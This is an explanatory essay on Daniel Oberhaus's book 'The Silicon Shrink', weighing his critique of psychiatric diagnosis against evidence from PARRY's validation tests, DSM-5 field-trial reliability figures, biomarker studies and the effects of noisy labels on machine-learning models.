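# Daniel Oberhaus's critique of psychiatry's scientific foundations as a basis for AI

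## The argument of "The Silicon Shrink" and the early history behind it

*The Silicon Shrink: How Artificial Intelligence Made the World an Asylum* is a book by the science writer Daniel Oberhaus about the use of artificial intelligence in psychiatry. MIT Press published it in February 2025. Oberhaus argues that psychiatry does not understand mental disorders well enough for AI to diagnose or treat them at scale. He was a staff writer at the technology magazine WIRED and later founded Haus, a communications agency for technology companies. In SecureTalk's *AI Therapy* (2025), a podcast interview, he said that he started writing the book in 2018 and that most publishers turned it down because they thought its audience would be too small.

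*The Silicon Shrink* grew out of the suicide of Oberhaus's younger sister, Paige. Hannah Drayson (2025), reviewing the book in the journal *Leonardo*, describes a note he found among Paige's belongings. Paige had drawn a pile of diagnoses, dysfunctions and traumatic events, the suspected causes of her illness, and written beside it "NO ONE KNOWS WHAT THIS IS". Oberhaus also went through the data on her devices. Becky Ferreira, reviewing the book in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) issue, quotes him wondering whether algorithms on Paige's phone or laptop could have detected her distress in time for someone to step in. So he came to the subject with some hope for the technology.

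Oberhaus uses the term psychiatric artificial intelligence, or PAI, for any AI that people use to detect, diagnose, monitor or treat mental disorders. It includes therapy chatbots, programs that read emotions from faces, software that scans social media for signs of suicidal intent, and the system that a crisis hotline uses to decide whose message to answer first. Much of PAI is digital phenotyping, which infers a person's mental state from data their devices produce, such as typing speed, location and call records. Oberhaus gives the name "swipe psychiatry" to psychiatry that relies on such data to predict and influence people's mental health.

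His case against PAI uses a few technical terms. A biomarker is a measurable biological sign of a disease, such as high blood sugar in diabetes. Reliability is the degree to which different clinicians give the same patient the same diagnosis. Validity is the degree to which a diagnosis picks out a real and distinct condition. Clinicians can agree perfectly on a diagnosis that lacks validity, just as any two astrologers will agree that a person born on 1 August is a Leo, though their agreement is not evidence of that person's character. A label is the answer attached to a training example, which a model learns to reproduce. When someone marks an email as spam, for example, the mark is a label for the spam filter. In PAI the label is usually a diagnosis or a questionnaire score.

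### The argument

Put together from the interview and the reviews, the argument goes like this:

1. Psychiatry lacks biomarkers. Oberhaus told SecureTalk that it has "not a single biomarker for a single disease that it claims to treat". A psychiatrist therefore diagnoses from symptoms, much as if a doctor could see a fever but had no way to look for the virus.
2. Its categories rest on consensus. Committees wrote the symptom lists in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's list of disorders, and Oberhaus points out that lobbying put post-traumatic stress disorder into the manual and took homosexuality out of it.
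3. AI learns from those categories. A model that finds patterns in phone data or speech still has to tie them to something, and that something is typically a disorder as the DSM defines it.
4. AI therefore spreads the uncertainty at scale. Clinicians used to work mostly inside hospitals and consulting rooms, whereas software can apply the same doubtful categories to anyone with a phone.

Kirkus Reviews' notice of *The Silicon Shrink* repeats the book's figure that there are 227 ways to qualify for a diagnosis of depression, which makes the point about consensus more concrete. The number follows from the DSM's rule that a patient must have at least five of nine symptoms, including at least one of low mood and loss of interest. There are 256 ways to pick five or more of the nine symptoms, and 29 of those include neither low mood nor loss of interest, which leaves 227. Two patients can both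 meet the rule with only one symptom in common. This is a good reason to suspect that "depression" covers several different things, but it isn't proof, since a single disease can also look different from one patient to the next.

Oberhaus relies heavily on the difference between reliability and validity. In his telling, the DSM's checklists were meant only to get clinicians to agree with one another, and they failed even at that. A model could do better on agreement, because every copy of it will give the same answer to the same data, but its answers would be no more valid than the labels they are based on. Oberhaus knows that researchers hope to use device data first to make the measurement of mental disorders reliable, and then to build valid categories on the better measurements. He told SecureTalk that he loves that goal but that the results so far do not support it.

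His best-known line compares PAI to "grafting physics onto astrology". MIT Technology Review explains that the data from digital phenotyping may be as exact as measurements of the planets' positions, but psychiatry then fits them into a framework of unreliable assumptions. The comparison works well as a warning about precision, because recording every movement of a thumb does not help anyone who cannot say what mania is. But it exaggerates psychiatry's weakness, and Oberhaus's own remarks are milder. He accepts that the suffering is real and that behaviour is one dimension of mental disorder. He also calls cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, one of the most successful programmes there has been for patients, and nobody could claim similar success for astrology. His praise for the therapy also matters for his argument, because it means that a treatment can help people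 whose disorder has no known biology.

Oberhaus blames psychiatry, not AI, for the crisis. He says he loves AI and is rooting for it to succeed. In his view, problems such as biased data arise wherever people apply AI, but psychiatry is different because nobody can check the model's answer against the truth. The publisher's description, reprinted on New Books in Psychology's episode page for *Daniel Oberhaus, "The Silicon Shrink"*, also attributes the risk less to technical shortcomings than to flawed models of mental disorder. If that is right, a far more capable model trained on the same labels would be open to the same doubt.

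He also makes a simpler complaint that is easily confused with this one. He says he does not know whether the existing tools work, whether they are safe or whether they are better than what patients already have, and his personal guess is "probably not" on each question. Clinical trials could answer those questions without anyone first deciding what depression is.

### The surveillance claim

The book's subtitle comes from a further conclusion about surveillance. In a passage quoted by MIT Technology Review, Oberhaus writes that PAI leads to a future in which everyone may be a patient in "an algorithmic asylum administered by digital wardens", with no escape wherever there is an internet connection. In the interview he points to monitoring software in schools, offices, prisons and courthouses, and argues that people find it hard to object to surveillance that is supposed to be for their own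 good. This conclusion doesn't follow from the weakness of psychiatric diagnoses alone. It also requires that institutions outside medicine adopt these tools and act on the output, and that the people under observation cannot refuse. An employer who tracked its staff's moods would be no less intrusive, and perhaps more so, if psychiatry had an excellent biomarker for every disorder. And if only consenting patients ever used the tools, there would be no asylum, even if the diagnoses were as poor as Oberhaus thinks. The surveillance claim therefore needs evidence about law and business, and a reader can accept it without accepting the critique of diagnosis, or the reverse.

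### Rosenblatt, Weizenbaum and Colby

Oberhaus presents PAI as the product of a relationship between psychiatry and AI that is some seventy years old. He says modern drug-based psychiatry began around the time of the Dartmouth conference, the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. One of his examples is the Perceptron of 1958, among the first neural networks that people could train on examples instead of programming by hand. Its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, was a psychologist. This is some evidence that early AI drew on the study of the mind, but little evidence of a link to psychiatry in particular, since the Perceptron neither diagnosed nor treated anyone.

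A better example is ELIZA, a chatbot that MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum finished in 1966. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who reflects the patient's words back. The program picked out a phrase from the user's sentence and returned it inside a stock question, such as why the user remembered it just now. Weizenbaum wanted to study how people communicate with machines, and a therapist who mostly asks questions was easy to program. He was alarmed to find that people were happy to confide in ELIZA even when they knew it was a program.

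Weizenbaum's objection was moral. As Drayson summarises it, accepting such a machine as good enough means treating human healers as information processors too, and strips therapy of its humanity. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum allowed that computers can make psychiatric judgments and may sometimes reach correct ones, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He would have refused the computer a psychiatric role even if every diagnosis in the manual were sound. Oberhaus's main argument, by contrast, does not exclude such a role, and Kirkus Reviews notes that he does not rule out good uses of AI in future.

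Kenneth Colby was a psychiatrist who had practised as a psychoanalyst and, according to Oberhaus, left psychoanalysis because it lacked scientific rigour. Colby thought anyone who understood a mental disorder should be able to build a working model of it. At Stanford, he and his colleagues built PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient, with the human at the keyboard taking the part of the psychiatrist. Its funders included the US National Institute of Mental Health and the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the defence agency behind the ARPANET, from which the internet grew.

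Both programs were available to try when the agency presented the ARPANET in public at a conference in October 1972. Visitors could use any of 36 terminals to try chess, air traffic control, DOCTOR or PARRY. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's protocols, also connected the two chatbots to each other for fun. Oberhaus prints the transcript and calls the result nonsense.

### How PARRY worked

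In *Artificial Paranoia*, Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) set out the theory behind the program. They thought paranoia was at its core a false belief that other people intend harm. On their account, a paranoid person scans what others say for threats and insults, finds them where nobody meant any, and then retaliates or withdraws. Drayson traces the idea to the psychologist Silvan Tomkins, who understood paranoia as a defence against shame.

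PARRY's character was a single man of 28, a post office clerk who bet on horses. He had quarrelled with a bookmaker and attacked him, and now feared that the bookmaker's friends in the underworld would have him killed. When an interviewer typed a sentence, the program searched it for known words and phrases and classed it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. It then adjusted three numbers, on a scale from 0 to 20, that stood for fear, anger and mistrust. An insult raised anger, a physical threat raised fear, and a rise in either one raised mistrust. For fear and anger the rule was

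new level = old level + *r* × (20 − old level),

where *r* depended on the provocation. With an *r* of 0.3, an insult lifts anger from 0 to 6, but only from 10 to 13 if the patient is already angry. After each exchange anger fell by 1 and fear by 0.3, while mistrust fell by just 0.05, towards a floor that went up with every new provocation. An interviewer who had once frightened or angered PARRY could not fully win back its trust. The program then chose a reply from lists of ready-made sentences: a hostile one if anger was high, an evasive one if fear and mistrust were.

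Colby and colleagues acknowledged that they had picked the numbers somewhat arbitrarily and were not trying to explain how anyone becomes paranoid. They also saw that paranoia suited a program that could interpret very little English. When PARRY could not interpret a question, it could return to the subject of gangsters, and the interviewer would take this for the rigidity of a paranoid patient.

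### What the psychiatrists could and could not tell

Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1973) gives the fullest account of the tests. Eight psychiatrists each conducted two interviews by teletype, one with a psychiatric inpatient diagnosed as paranoid and one with PARRY. They did not know that a program might be answering. After every reply, they rated how paranoid the patient seemed, from 0 to 9, and explained their ratings aloud. Only three patients took part, one of them in six interviews. A member of the team corrected the psychiatrists' typing errors before their messages reached PARRY, because a misspelling could disrupt the program's replies.

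Another 33 psychiatrists, from a random sample of 105, rated the transcripts. They gave almost nothing but zeros to interviews with patients who were not paranoid, so the teletype itself did not make people look ill. Across both groups, judges rated one interviewee more paranoid than the other in 35 pairs, and in 15 of these (43 per cent) it was PARRY rather than the patient. Colby considered this close enough to an even split to call the simulation a success. That seems generous, because much of the apparent match comes from averaging two versions of PARRY. The judges found the strong version, which had fixed delusions, more paranoid than the real patients, and the weak version, which was merely suspicious, less paranoid.

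The better-known result concerns a different question. In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients ...*, Colby and Hilf (1972) posted pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists and asked which of the two "patients" was the computer. They then tried 100 computer scientists. Both groups did about as well as chance, with correct answers from 21 of the 41 psychiatrists and 32 of the 67 computer scientists who replied.

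Colby himself then showed that this result meant little. He built a version of PARRY that ignored the interviewer and printed its stock sentences at random. Of the 69 psychiatrists who answered the same question about this version, 34 were right. "When a poor model, such as a random one, passes a test," he wrote, the test is probably weak. More specific questions revealed differences. Psychiatrists who rated transcripts on twelve separate traits scored PARRY well above the real patients for failing to understand language, disordered thought and bizarreness, but scored the patients higher for delusions. The random version scored even higher than PARRY on the first three traits.

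One of the interviews in *Validation* suggests how such a limited program could pass for a patient. A psychiatrist asked PARRY whether it had been actively trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY replied that no one has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that this did not follow from the question, but thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly, and so read a fault in the software as a possible symptom.

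The psychiatrists could only guess whether a transcript came from a person or a program, but they separated paranoid patients from other patients with little trouble when rating how paranoid the speaker was. In an earlier study by Hilf, 94 per cent of judges agreed on such ratings. The tests therefore do not show that psychiatrists cannot recognise mental illness. They are decent evidence of reliability, meaning that psychiatrists share a picture of how paranoid people talk, and that the picture is definite enough for a programmer to turn it into rules. They cannot establish validity, because a program can produce the right sentences by a mechanism that has nothing in common with the one in a patient's head, and the random version needed hardly any mechanism at all.

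### Why Colby came to doubt the diagnoses

Colby knew that paranoia was a favourable case. Colby and Hilf wrote in 1972 that many psychiatric categories were unreliable, meaning that clinicians seldom agreed on them, but they named "paranoid" as an exception. That agreement held only for the broad term. Colby and colleagues had already reported low agreement on the official subtypes, such as paranoid personality and paranoid schizophrenia.

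The work on PARRY gave Colby a second reason for doubt. A programmer who wants to simulate a disorder needs a theory that specifies what leads to what, and Colby found that most theories of paranoia were too vague for any observation to count against them. Drayson reports that this shortage of usable models, and a series of 1970s studies that weakened confidence in psychiatric diagnosis, made him increasingly critical of his own field. In 1983 he and James Spar published *The Fundamental Crisis in Psychiatry: Unreliability of Diagnosis*.

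Colby reached something close to Oberhaus's view of psychiatry four decades earlier, though he complained mainly that clinicians disagreed, while Oberhaus also doubts that there is a distinct disease for them to agree about. Colby also drew a different conclusion. According to Oberhaus, he always dreamed of a chatbot therapist in everyone's pocket, and he evidently thought that a computer might help patients even while psychiatrists disagreed about what to call their illnesses.

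## Are psychiatry's diagnoses as weak as Oberhaus says?

Colby published his book on unreliable diagnoses in 1983, after American psychiatry had rewritten its manual to address that problem. The new edition, DSM-III, came out in 1980 (Oberhaus says "around the 1970s") and introduced the symptom checklists that Oberhaus objects to.

Psychiatrists had good reason to want checklists. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab's *You Aren't In The DSM* (2025) describes a 1949 study in which three clinicians agreed on a patient's specific diagnosis only 20 per cent of the time. In 1971 Robert Kendell and colleagues showed American and British psychiatrists videotaped interviews with the same eight patients. For some patients, most of the Americans diagnosed schizophrenia while most of the British diagnosed manic depression, a personality disorder or a neurosis.

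The old definitions did little to prevent this. DSM-II described anxiety neurosis as "anxious over-concern extending to panic" and left the rest to the clinician. The current manual requires excessive worry on more days than not for at least six months, at least three symptoms from a list of six, and significant distress or impairment, so two clinicians can at least go through the same questions.

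Oberhaus is nearly right that the checklists were meant only to produce agreement, but some of the psychiatrists behind them also hoped they would help research. They believed mental illnesses were distinct biological diseases that researchers would find once everyone was studying the same patients. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) gives the reasoning: if two clinicians can't pick out the same patients, nobody can expect those patients to share a cause or respond to the same treatment.

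The hope mostly failed. If schizophrenia were one disease, family history, genes and the course of the illness should all give it roughly the same boundaries. By the 1990s it was becoming obvious that they did not. According to Aftab, studies of relatives suggested a broad spectrum of conditions, patients' prognoses suggested a narrow one, and many of the genes involved were also linked to bipolar disorder and autism. This is better evidence for Oberhaus's view than how the committees worked.

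### What the lobbying shows

Oberhaus prefers to argue from two political episodes. He told SecureTalk that post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) entered DSM-III because Vietnam War veterans needed care that insurers would not pay for without a diagnosis, so the veterans lobbied for one. Miller, Wolf and Keane (2022) confirm that PTSD entered the manual in DSM-III. Oberhaus also says that homosexuality counted as a mental disease until DSM-III. The American Psychiatric Association removed it from DSM-II in 1973, after activists' protests, although DSM-III still had a diagnosis for people distressed by their own homosexuality.

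"I can't go to the APA and lobby cancer out of existence," Oberhaus says. But the two cases differ, and neither fully supports his point.

The lobbying explains why PTSD is in the manual, but it isn't evidence of whether the condition exists. Military doctors in the Second World War had already concluded that extreme stress could leave ordinary people with lasting mental health problems, and their ideas shaped the first DSM in 1952. Psychiatrists went on disputing where PTSD belonged in the manual. Miller and colleagues quote the 1987 edition, which called PTSD's place among the anxiety disorders controversial because the main symptom is reliving the trauma. DSM-5 eventually gave such conditions their own chapter.

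The argument over whether homosexuality was a disorder was about values. Finding a biomarker for homosexuality would not have made it an illness. Calling something a disorder is partly a judgment that it harms the person who has it, and a laboratory test can't settle that. So some of what Oberhaus treats as missing science would still be debated however good the science became.

Committees decide who is ill in other fields of medicine too. In 2017 American heart specialists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure, and millions of people acquired a diagnosis without any change in their bodies. But blood pressure can be measured and has a known relation to strokes and heart attacks, so outsiders can check whether the committee chose sensibly. Psychiatric committees have less evidence of this kind, which makes their independence more important. Aftab reports that 69 per cent of the DSM-5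 task force had financial links to the pharmaceutical industry. Whether those links affected any diagnosis is still disputed.

### How often clinicians agree

Oberhaus says the checklists failed even at producing agreement. The best test of this claim is the field trials the association ran at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada before publishing DSM-5 in 2013. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, 4 hours to 2 weeks apart, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. They used their normal interview style and then filled in a computerised checklist. The trials enrolled patients as they arrived, including those with several disorders, whom earlier trials had often excluded.

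The trials measured agreement between clinicians with kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is hard to interpret by itself, so the table converts it into the probability that a second clinician confirms the first one's diagnosis. If a share *p* of patients receive the diagnosis, that probability is *p* + kappa × (1 − *p*). The table covers four disorders in adults, with *p* averaged over the sites.

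| Diagnosis | Kappa (95% confidence interval) | Share of patients diagnosed | Chance that a second clinician confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | 0.67 (0.59 to 0.75) | 44% | 82% |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.59) | 25% | 60% |
| Major depression | 0.28 (0.20 to 0.35) | 30% | 50% |
| Generalized anxiety | 0.20 (0.02 to 0.36) | 20% | 36% |

When one clinician diagnosed major depression, the second agreed about half the time. If the second had diagnosed 30 per cent of patients at random, they would have agreed 30 per cent of the time. That is a poor result for one of psychiatry's most common diagnoses. Agreement was far better for PTSD, which Oberhaus gives as an example of a disease that lobbyists created.

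David Kupfer, who chaired the association's DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that most diagnoses had "good to very good reliability". This is accurate on the trials' own scale, on which 14 of 23 diagnoses reached at least "good", but "good" on that scale starts at a kappa of 0.40. The results also varied widely between hospitals. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio.

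The criteria for depression had not changed since the previous edition, so the new manual wasn't to blame for the poor result. One explanation is that many patients had several disorders at once. A clinician might diagnose PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems in a veteran, while a colleague put all the symptoms down to PTSD, so that they agreed only about PTSD. An accompanying editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, adds that the criteria for depression cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment. It also points out that the clinicians had to decide after a single interview with little outside information, whereas a psychiatrist in practice can see how an illness develops. But these were trained clinicians at academic centres, and a busy clinic might do worse.

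Defenders of the manual reply that doctors in other fields disagree too. The team behind the trials expected levels of agreement closer to those for medical diagnoses in ordinary clinics than to those in earlier DSM trials, which had used carefully selected patients and highly trained interviewers. The comparison with other fields is reasonable if the doctors are doing similar tasks. Two doctors who look at the same X-ray or video have an easier task than two who meet a patient a week apart. But even if psychiatrists agreed as often as other doctors, that would answer only part of the complaint, because a biopsy can often show which of two radiologists is right about a lump, while psychiatrists who disagree about depression have no comparable test and can only talk to the patient again.

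"It didn't work" is therefore too sweeping. The checklists work fairly well for PTSD, autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (the last two had kappas of 0.69 and 0.61 in children), but badly for depression and generalized anxiety.

### 227 kinds of depression and 636,120 kinds of PTSD

The other common argument against the categories is that each one covers too many different patients. The most striking number is in the title of Galatzer-Levy and Bryant's 2013 paper, *636,120 Ways to Have Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. *Stellate ganglion block treats posttraumatic stress*, a paper on a PTSD treatment, also credits them with the figure of 227 ways to have depression.

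The PTSD figure is easy to reproduce. DSM-5 sorts 20 symptoms into four groups and requires a minimum number from each:

- at least one of 5 symptoms of reliving the trauma, which gives 31 combinations
- at least one of 2 kinds of avoidance, which gives 3
- at least two of 7 changes in thinking and mood, which gives 120
- at least two of 6 signs of being on edge, which gives 57

The 120, for instance, is the 128 possible subsets of seven symptoms minus the empty one and the seven with only one symptom. Multiplying the four numbers gives 31 × 3 × 120 × 57 = 636,120. The same calculation for the previous edition, which had 17 symptoms in three groups, gives 79,794. The number of ways to have PTSD rose eightfold because a committee added three symptoms and rearranged the groups, so it can't be a good measure of how much patients vary.

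The number of symptom combinations for depression depends just as much on how symptoms are counted. The DSM treats insomnia and sleeping too much as one symptom, and weight gain and weight loss as another. Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried (2021), in *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers*, report that counting such symptoms separately raises the number of combinations from 227 to as many as 10,377. Under that count, two patients with the diagnosis may share no symptoms.

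Many of these combinations do occur. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues cite a study by Zimmerman's group that found 170 of the 227 among 1,566 outpatients, and another that used the finer distinctions and found 1,030 combinations among 3,703 patients. But counting combinations gives one patient's unique combination the same weight as one shared by thousands. Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda (2020) point out in *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity* that if 99.999 per cent of depressed patients had identical symptoms and the rest were spread over the other 226 combinations, the count would still be 227.

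Spiller, Duek and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Structure in Mental Disorder Presentations*, measured how often each combination of symptoms occurred among 155,474 people with symptoms of PTSD, depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. In each of the four samples, the most common 1 per cent of combinations covered between 33.1 and 78.6 per cent of the people. According to National Elf Service's *The many faces of mental disorders*, the ten most common combinations accounted for 55.4 per cent of people with depression and 70.4 per cent of those with PTSD. The data came mostly from US veterans, and the diagnoses from questionnaires, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Still, people with PTSD are clearly not spread evenly across the 636,120 possible combinations. But nearly half of the people with depression had a combination outside the top ten, and research on typical patients may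 not apply to them.

A more direct way to test the categories is to ignore them and group symptoms statistically by how often they occur together. *DSM Disorders Disappear in Statistical Clustering of Psychiatric Symptoms* explains that in such analyses, many classic DSM disorders break up into smaller, more uniform syndromes or merge into larger clusters. This supports Oberhaus more than the big numbers do. It suggests that the symptoms have a real structure and that the manual often divides them in the wrong places.

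### Is there really not a single biomarker?

Taken literally, Oberhaus's claim that psychiatry has no biological tests for its disorders is false. Under DSM-5's criteria, a low level of hypocretin, a brain chemical that helps people stay awake, counts as evidence of narcolepsy. DSM-5 also lists dementia due to Alzheimer's disease, whose characteristic proteins doctors can detect with brain scans, spinal fluid tests and, since 2025, a blood test cleared by American regulators.

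He could answer that neurologists and sleep specialists look after most of these patients. That is fair, but it also helps explain why psychiatry has so few diagnoses with known physical causes. When researchers find the physical cause of a mental illness, other doctors tend to take it over, which leaves psychiatry with the illnesses that nobody has explained yet. A century ago, for example, asylums held many people with "general paralysis of the insane", until researchers traced the condition to syphilis.

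Oberhaus is right about most psychiatric diagnoses. In *Can Mental Health Care Become More Human by Becoming More Digital*, Galatzer-Levy, Aranovich and Insel (2023) write that there are no laboratory tests for bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or depression, and that the diagnostic labels represent a clinical consensus. All three have worked on digital tools for mental health, so they are hardly opposed to the kind of work Oberhaus criticizes.

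Researchers have looked for biomarkers of depression in brain scans. According to the Brain & Behavior Research Foundation's *Large Machine-Learning Study Searches for Diagnostic Biomarkers in Major Depressive Disorder*, small early studies used machine learning to tell depressed from healthy people with an accuracy above 80 per cent. But a model can do well on a small sample by picking up quirks of the particular people or the scanner, and larger studies have been disappointing. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning–Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder*, Ernsting, Hahn and Winter (2024) tested algorithms on the main types of brain scan from 1,801 patients and healthy volunteers, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time.

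An even larger study from 2025, *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth*, pooled scans of 2,772 depressed and 4,240 healthy people from 31 sites. The researchers gave two models detailed measurements of the thickness and folding of the brain's surface, then tested them on sites the models had not seen. A deep neural network scored 51 per cent and a simpler method 53 per cent on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for patients and for healthy people, so that a coin toss scores 50 per cent.

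These failures don't show that depression has no biology. The models learned from clinicians' diagnoses, and if "depression" covers several conditions, a brain abnormality in one of them would be hard to find. Studies do find average differences between patients and healthy people. But as Aftab wrote in *It's Time for Us to Stop Being So Defensive About Criticisms* (Psychiatric Times, 2022), the differences are often small, many patients lack them, and many healthy people have them. A clinician therefore couldn't reliably use them to diagnose an individual.

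### The 2013 dispute

The most authoritative source Oberhaus cites is the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the main public funder of research on mental illness in the United States. He says the institute recognised that the DSM did not work and in 2013 "stopped allowing" research projects to be based on its symptom criteria.

The institute's director at the time was Thomas Insel, who later co-wrote the 2023 article on digital care. Shortly before DSM-5 came out, he said publicly that the manual lacked scientific validity and that "patients deserve better". He announced that the institute would steer its research away from DSM categories. This seriously damaged the manual's prestige, but it was a change in funding priorities, not a ban. Insel considered the manual's strength to be reliability, meaning that clinicians who use it tend to agree, and its weakness to be validity, so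 he supports Oberhaus only on validity. Two weeks later, he and the association's president-elect issued a joint statement that called the DSM, together with the World Health Organization's classification, the best information available for diagnosing patients.

Insel's alternative was the Research Domain Criteria, a research framework his institute was already developing. A researcher picks a basic function, such as the response to threat or reward, and measures it across people with various diagnoses or none, instead of comparing people who have a DSM diagnosis with people who don't. The measurements can include genes, brain activity, behaviour and what people say about themselves. A researcher could then find that a disturbed response to reward matters in some cases of depression and some of schizophrenia, which comparisons based on DSM diagnoses could miss.

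The framework has produced new findings, but Aftab judges that it is still very far from clinical use, and the institute says it is not meant as a diagnostic guide. The DSM's developers also wanted to move towards measuring symptoms by degree, but DSM-5 kept its traditional categories. More than a decade later there is still no replacement, and the psychologist Eiko Fried (2026) doubts that there should be just one. He argues in *JAMA Psychiatry* that clinicians, researchers and policymakers have different priorities, so no single classification will suit them all equally well.

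### Useful without being diseases

Aftab accepts most of the evidence against the categories. He agrees that they are not disease entities like rubella or Huntington's disease, which each have a defined cause and distinct course. But he denies that this makes them worthless. Across large groups, people with different diagnoses differ in how their illness develops and which treatments they respond to. He considers the DSM "a practical, serviceable tool" that describes meaningful patterns of symptoms without explaining them.

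Other doctors also use diagnoses of this kind. A neurologist diagnoses migraine by asking about the headaches, since no blood test or scan can confirm it. Heart failure is a syndrome that can follow from a heart attack, a faulty valve or an infection. Oberhaus acknowledges that other fields have syndromes too, but thinks that many psychiatric ones have little or no evidence behind them. The disagreement is therefore about how much each diagnosis predicts, which varies. A doctor may learn a good deal about which drugs to try from a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, even if it turns out to be three diseases. "Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder", which the field trials also tested, had a kappa of about zero in adults, which means that clinicians agreed on it about as often as they would by chance, so it can't predict anything.

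This defence seems right to me as far as it goes, but it relies on the clinician.

Aftab quotes the psychiatrist John Sadler as saying that the DSM takes people out of context only when someone separates it from good clinical practice. Aftab tells patients not to rely too heavily on the label he gives them, and he describes their symptoms in relation to their temperament, early experiences and current stresses. He cites a finding by the psychologist Woo-kyoung Ahn and her colleagues that laypeople see psychiatric categories as more real and more unified than clinicians do. A rough category does less harm when the person applying it knows that it is rough, and software that diagnoses people directly removes that person from the process.

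## What a model learns from disputed diagnoses

Oberhaus thinks software that diagnoses people takes on psychiatry's confusion about what depression is. Speaking to SecureTalk, he compared it with a program that recognises cats. If that program labels a dog as a cat, anyone can see the error, and in a hard case he could check the animal's DNA. With mental disorders, he says, "we can't actually define the cat", so when a model labels someone depressed, psychiatrists will disagree widely about the diagnosis and nobody knows whether the model is right.

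The eleven answers are a joke, and the DSM-5 field trials found far better agreement than that for some disorders. The comparison also confuses poor reliability with doubtful validity, which have very different effects on a model.

Suppose a company wants to detect depression from recorded speech. It collects recordings from thousands of people, each labeled with whether a clinician diagnosed the speaker with depression. The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers, which start out more or less arbitrary. It turns each recording into a guess, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the numbers to bring the guesses closer to the labels. The company then runs the model on recordings it had held back and reports the share of guesses that match the labels as the model's accuracy. So the company uses clinicians' labels both to train the model and to test it, and nobody examines the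 patients again at either stage.

Diagnostic labels can fail in three ways. Clinicians may make random errors, they may share a systematic error, or the category may not correspond to any agreed fact.

### Random and systematic errors

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 500 are depressed and 500 are healthy, assuming for now that there is a fact about who is which. Clinicians mislabel 20 per cent of them at random, meaning that their mistakes are unrelated to anything in the recordings. A model that diagnosed everyone correctly would match 800 of the 1,000 labels, so the company would report its accuracy as 80 per cent.

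A model can also become more accurate than the labels it learned from. Among people whose speech shows the signs of depression, about 80 per cent are labelled "depressed" and 20 per cent "healthy". The model cannot predict which people clinicians mislabelled, so its best guess is "depressed" for all of them, and that guess is right every time. This only works if depressed people really do sound different and the model has enough recordings for the majority label to be clear. Under those conditions, training averages out the clinicians' random mistakes, so the model doesn't reproduce their uncertainty.

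Now suppose the clinicians label 800 people correctly but all make the same mistake about the other 200, labelling them "depressed" when they are healthy and grieving for someone who has died. If grief is audible in the recordings, a model can learn to match all 1,000 labels. The company will then report 100 per cent accuracy even though the product is wrong about 200 people. A million more recordings with the same kind of labels would not help. To find the mistake, someone would need information from outside the labels, for example that most of the 200 felt better within months without treatment.

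Agreement between clinicians gives a rough idea of how much random error the labels contain. Suppose two clinicians see the same patients, half of whom are ill. Each clinician gets any patient wrong with probability *e*, whether or not the patient is ill and whatever the other clinician decides. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − *e*)² + *e*². Since each of them diagnoses half the patients, they would agree half the time by chance. Kappa is their agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that it could be:

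kappa = [(1 − *e*)² + *e*² − ½] ÷ ½ = (1 − 2*e*)²

The field trials' kappa of 0.28 for major depression gives an *e* of about 0.235, so a perfect model would match only about 76 per cent of one clinician's labels. For PTSD, with a kappa of 0.67, it would match about 91 per cent. If a company claims its model matches 90 per cent of ordinary clinical diagnoses of depression, the model may have learned to predict the clinicians' mistakes too.

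These figures depend on the assumptions. Clinicians in the trials diagnosed depression in 30 per cent of patients, not the assumed half. Using that rate and keeping the other assumptions lowers *e* to about 0.19, so a perfect model would match 81 per cent of the labels. The assumption of independent errors matters more. If two clinicians both mistake all 200 grieving people for depressed patients, they agree perfectly, so their kappa is 1 and the formula gives an error rate of zero, although the true rate is 20 per cent.

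### When there is nothing to be wrong about

Both calculations start by assuming who is really ill, which nobody can look up for real bereaved people. Before 2013, clinicians following the DSM were not supposed to diagnose major depression in the first two months after a death unless the symptoms were unusually severe. DSM-5 dropped this exception. A widow with five symptoms six weeks after the funeral might have no disorder under the old manual and major depression under the new one. Psychiatrists argued about the change using evidence on how such people fare, but they also disagreed, as they had over homosexuality, about what should count as an illness.

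One model could match every label under the old rule and another every label under the new rule, and the two would disagree about the widow. Neither model's true error rate is defined until someone decides what the diagnosis is supposed to identify. Predicting probabilities instead of labels doesn't solve this problem. If 60 per cent of clinicians would diagnose depression in a certain kind of patient, a well-trained model will give a 60 per cent probability of depression. That is the probability that a clinician would make the diagnosis. Reading it as the chance that the patient is ill assumes that there is a distinct illness for clinicians to detect.

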